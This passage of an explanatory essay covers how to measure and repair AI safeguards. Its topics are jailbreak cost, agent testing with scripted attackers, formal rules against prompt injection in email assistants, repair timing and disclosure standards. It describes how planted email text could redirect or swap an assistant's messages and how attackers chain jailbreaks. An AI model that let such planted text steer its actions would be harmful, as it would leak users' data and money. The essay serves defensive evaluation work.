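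OpenAI worries less about jailbreaks that work for only one task, because a serious cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of steps. It says that the cost rises exponentially if every step needs a separate jailbreak. That depends on what happens after a failure. If an attacker can keep trying and each step takes an hour, 100 steps take 100 hours, which is a steady increase. If a single failure gets the attacker banned and each step has a 95% chance of success, the chance of completing all 100 is

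$$0.95^{100} \approx 0.006$$

or less than 1%. Exponential protection therefore comes from detecting and banning the attacker, and it weakens if the attacker can open another account and continue.

Instead of searching for a prompt injection attack that works on an agent, a tester can replace the model with a short program that makes whatever tool calls an attacker would want, and record which ones the surrounding software allows. If the software limits payments to $100 a day without approval, an attacker can take at most $100 a day from each user through payments, however skilled the attacker is.

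The test result can still make an application seem safer than it is. An attack that works on 10,000 users at once could steal $1 million in a day. Testers may also overlook a harmful sequence of calls because each call looks harmless.

### How quickly and how well developers repair weaknesses

The time from discovery to repair measures how long attackers can use a known weakness, but it depends on the starting point. Cline's repair, for example, took half an hour from Khan's public description but 39 days from his first report. The repair also left the stolen token working, so the measurement should have continued until the maintainers cancelled the token.

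A developer can also end the danger by withdrawing the product. On 12 June 2026, the US government barred non-US citizens from using Claude Fable 5, reportedly because Amazon had found a jailbreak that let it search for cyber vulnerabilities. Anthropic couldn't tell which users were citizens, so it suspended access for everyone. On 30 June, it announced the model's return with a new system for detecting jailbreaks, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #76*. Users went without the model for 18 days, but attackers may have had the jailbreak for a longer or shorter time before the suspension.

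Repairing a jailbreak quickly matters less if a small change to the attack gets around the repair. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the jailbreaks that AISI had reported for GPT-5.6, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. OpenAI also tests new models against old jailbreaks, which can reveal that an earlier repair has stopped working, but not whether the repair covers variants of the attack.

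A better test would be to give the repaired system back to the team that broke it and time them again. If they needed six hours the first time and 20 minutes the second, the repair probably blocked only one version of the attack. If they needed 60 hours the second time, it probably removed something the attack depended on. The team will have learned from its first attempt, so the developer could also give a new team a written description of the old attack.

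### A rule that software can guarantee

All these measures depend on which attackers take part in the test. Researchers can avoid this by formally defining a narrow problem and trying to prove that no attack exists. Image researchers did this by limiting how much an attacker could change an image's colours. The limit excluded most real attacks, but it let researchers compare methods and prove results for some defences.

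For an email assistant, a suitable rule might be that no text in an email can change the recipient of an outgoing message. Let u be the user's request, s the trusted data the assistant starts with, such as an address book, and e the text of the emails it reads. If R is the list of recipients, the rule is

$$R(u, s, e) = R(u, s, e') \quad\text{for every } u, s, e, e'$$

In other words, nobody can change who gets a message by rewriting the emails.

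A tester can refute this rule with one counterexample. They run the assistant twice with the same request and address book, changing only the text of one email. Because a model's choices can vary at random, they also have to use the same random numbers in both runs. If the assistant writes to Ann in the first run and a stranger in the second, the rule is false. If thousands of pairs of runs reveal no difference, there is only statistical evidence that the rule holds, and a better attacker may still find a counterexample.

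Proving the rule requires a suitable design, such as this one:

```
recipient = choose_recipient(user_request, address_book)
body      = model(user_request, emails)
send(to=recipient, text=body)
```

The first line never reads the emails, so changing them can't change `recipient`, and the last line uses that value unchanged. If the program has no other way of sending mail, the recipient is the same whatever the emails contain. The proof makes no assumption about the model, so it holds even if an attacker controls every word of `body`. CaMeL's guarantee about tool calls relies on similar reasoning.

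A proof like this can fail if one of its assumptions is false. Suppose the assistant can also update the address book from emails. On Monday, a stranger writes that Ann has a new address, and on Tuesday the user asks the assistant to write to Ann. Monday's email then determines where the message goes, even though Tuesday's emails have no effect on the recipient. The developer has to prevent such updates or require the user to approve them. An agent that can create a forwarding rule could also forward Ann's copy to a stranger without changing the recipient.

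The rule also forbids some ordinary tasks. If the user asks the assistant to reply to whoever sent an invoice, an email has to determine the recipient. If the user says to tell Ben once Ann has accepted, an email determines whether the assistant sends anything. A weaker rule allows the second task:

$$R(u, s, e) \subseteq A(u, s)$$

Under this rule, the assistant may write only to people on a list that software derives from the user's request and address book alone. The rule is easier to enforce because software can check each message as the assistant sends it, but it protects the user less. If the user asks the assistant to send Ann and Ben their salary letters, a planted text could get it to send each of them the other's letter, since both are permitted recipients.

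Neither rule covers the content of a message or other ways of leaking data. A developer would need a separate rule for each of these harms, and some, such as a misleading summary, have no obvious formal definition. "Harmful" text doesn't have one either, so this approach helps much less against jailbreaks.

Within these limits, developers can make progress by proving that a system enforces rules against more kinds of harm, or by enabling it to complete more tasks under the same rules. FIDES, for instance, stopped every attack in its test but completed only 50% of ordinary tasks with GPT-4o. A system that enforced the same policies and completed 70% would be a clear improvement.

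### Eliminating flaws or managing them

Two views of success follow from these measures. One is that developers should eliminate whole classes of flaws by design, as parameterised queries eliminate SQL injection wherever programmers use them. The other is that developers should expect attacks to continue and keep the losses tolerable, as email providers do with spam and banks do with fraud.

Elimination has the advantage that better attackers don't weaken it. A more efficient search or a more capable attacking model can't find a text that changes the recipient if no such text exists. The developer also does most of the work once, whereas a managed system needs new filters and tests for as long as people attack it.

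The case for management is that many useful tasks, such as handling refund requests, require the model to act on what it reads. Preventing that text from influencing the model at all would remove the reason for using it. Email remains useful even though filters miss some spam, because people can delete what gets through and providers learn from the messages users report.

Fraud is a less reassuring comparison than it seems. Most thefts happen separately, so a bank can learn from one and block the next, but a single prompt injection could hit 10,000 agents within an hour, before anybody reports it. Victims of a false summary may never report it at all. Some harms, such as giving someone instructions for a weapon, also can't be undone the way a bank can refund a payment.

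Managing the risk therefore makes sense when the harm is small, easy to notice and reversible. Eliminating it deserves the most effort where an action could do serious damage and developers can state the rule precisely, as with rules about making payments or who can receive private files. Dangerous knowledge is the hardest case, because its release can't be undone and no precise rule defines it. Making it harder for attackers to extract may be the best developers can do for now.

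### What developers should test and disclose

Governments have begun to say how developers should test their safeguards. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial testing, though the Act itself sets no maximum success rate for attacks. In Britain, AISI proposed principles for evaluating safeguards in February 2025. In May it published an example safety case, a structured argument that a system's risks are acceptably low. That September, it and the NCSC examined how far practices for reporting software vulnerabilities could apply to AI safeguards. AISI reported that an international network for AI measurement met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue work on best practice for evaluations.

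Private organisations have proposed more specific tests. A model meets FAR.AI's Minimal Standard if a fixed set of known jailbreak techniques, used alone or in combination, cannot reliably get usable help from it with cyberattacks or mass-casualty weapons. Timm and colleagues based the standard on defences that several companies already use, so a model that fails is behind current practice. They acknowledge that a model can pass and still be insecure, because the standard leaves out attacks that adapt to their target.

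MLCommons, an industry group that produces benchmarks, measures a "Resilience Gap", the difference between a system's normal safety score and its score under publicly known jailbreaks. The gap alone can mislead. A system that falls from 99% safe answers to 80% has a larger gap than one that falls from 60% to 55%, but it is still much safer, so a buyer needs both scores.

Test settings can matter as much as the choice of model. Cisco, which sells security products, found that attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 2.7% of the time with a single message and 24.7% of the time over several turns. Turning on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast lowered the multi-turn success rate by 45 percentage points. Cisco wants developers to disclose how such settings affect safety.

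A credible report on a defence would contain at least the following.

| Subject | What the report should state |
| --- | --- |
| Attacker | Access, knowledge of the defence, and the hours, queries and money spent |
| Security | Results of adaptive attacks by attempt and by scenario, with and without the defence |
| Utility | Ordinary tasks completed and harmless requests refused, at the same settings |
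| Settings | Model version, filters, number of turns, and whether reasoning was on |
| Consequences | The most harmful actions available to an attacker who succeeds |
| Repairs | Dates of discovery, report and repair, and the result of attacking the repaired system |
| Independence | Who ran the tests, who paid them, and whether they could publish bad results |

Developers have good reason to withhold the attacks themselves. OpenAI publishes a summary of its internal report on GPT-5.6's safeguards but withholds details that could help attackers. FAR.AI offers its unredacted results to governments, AI developers and established security researchers. A developer could share its own unredacted test results in the same way, and let an outside reader state publicly whether those results support the published figures.
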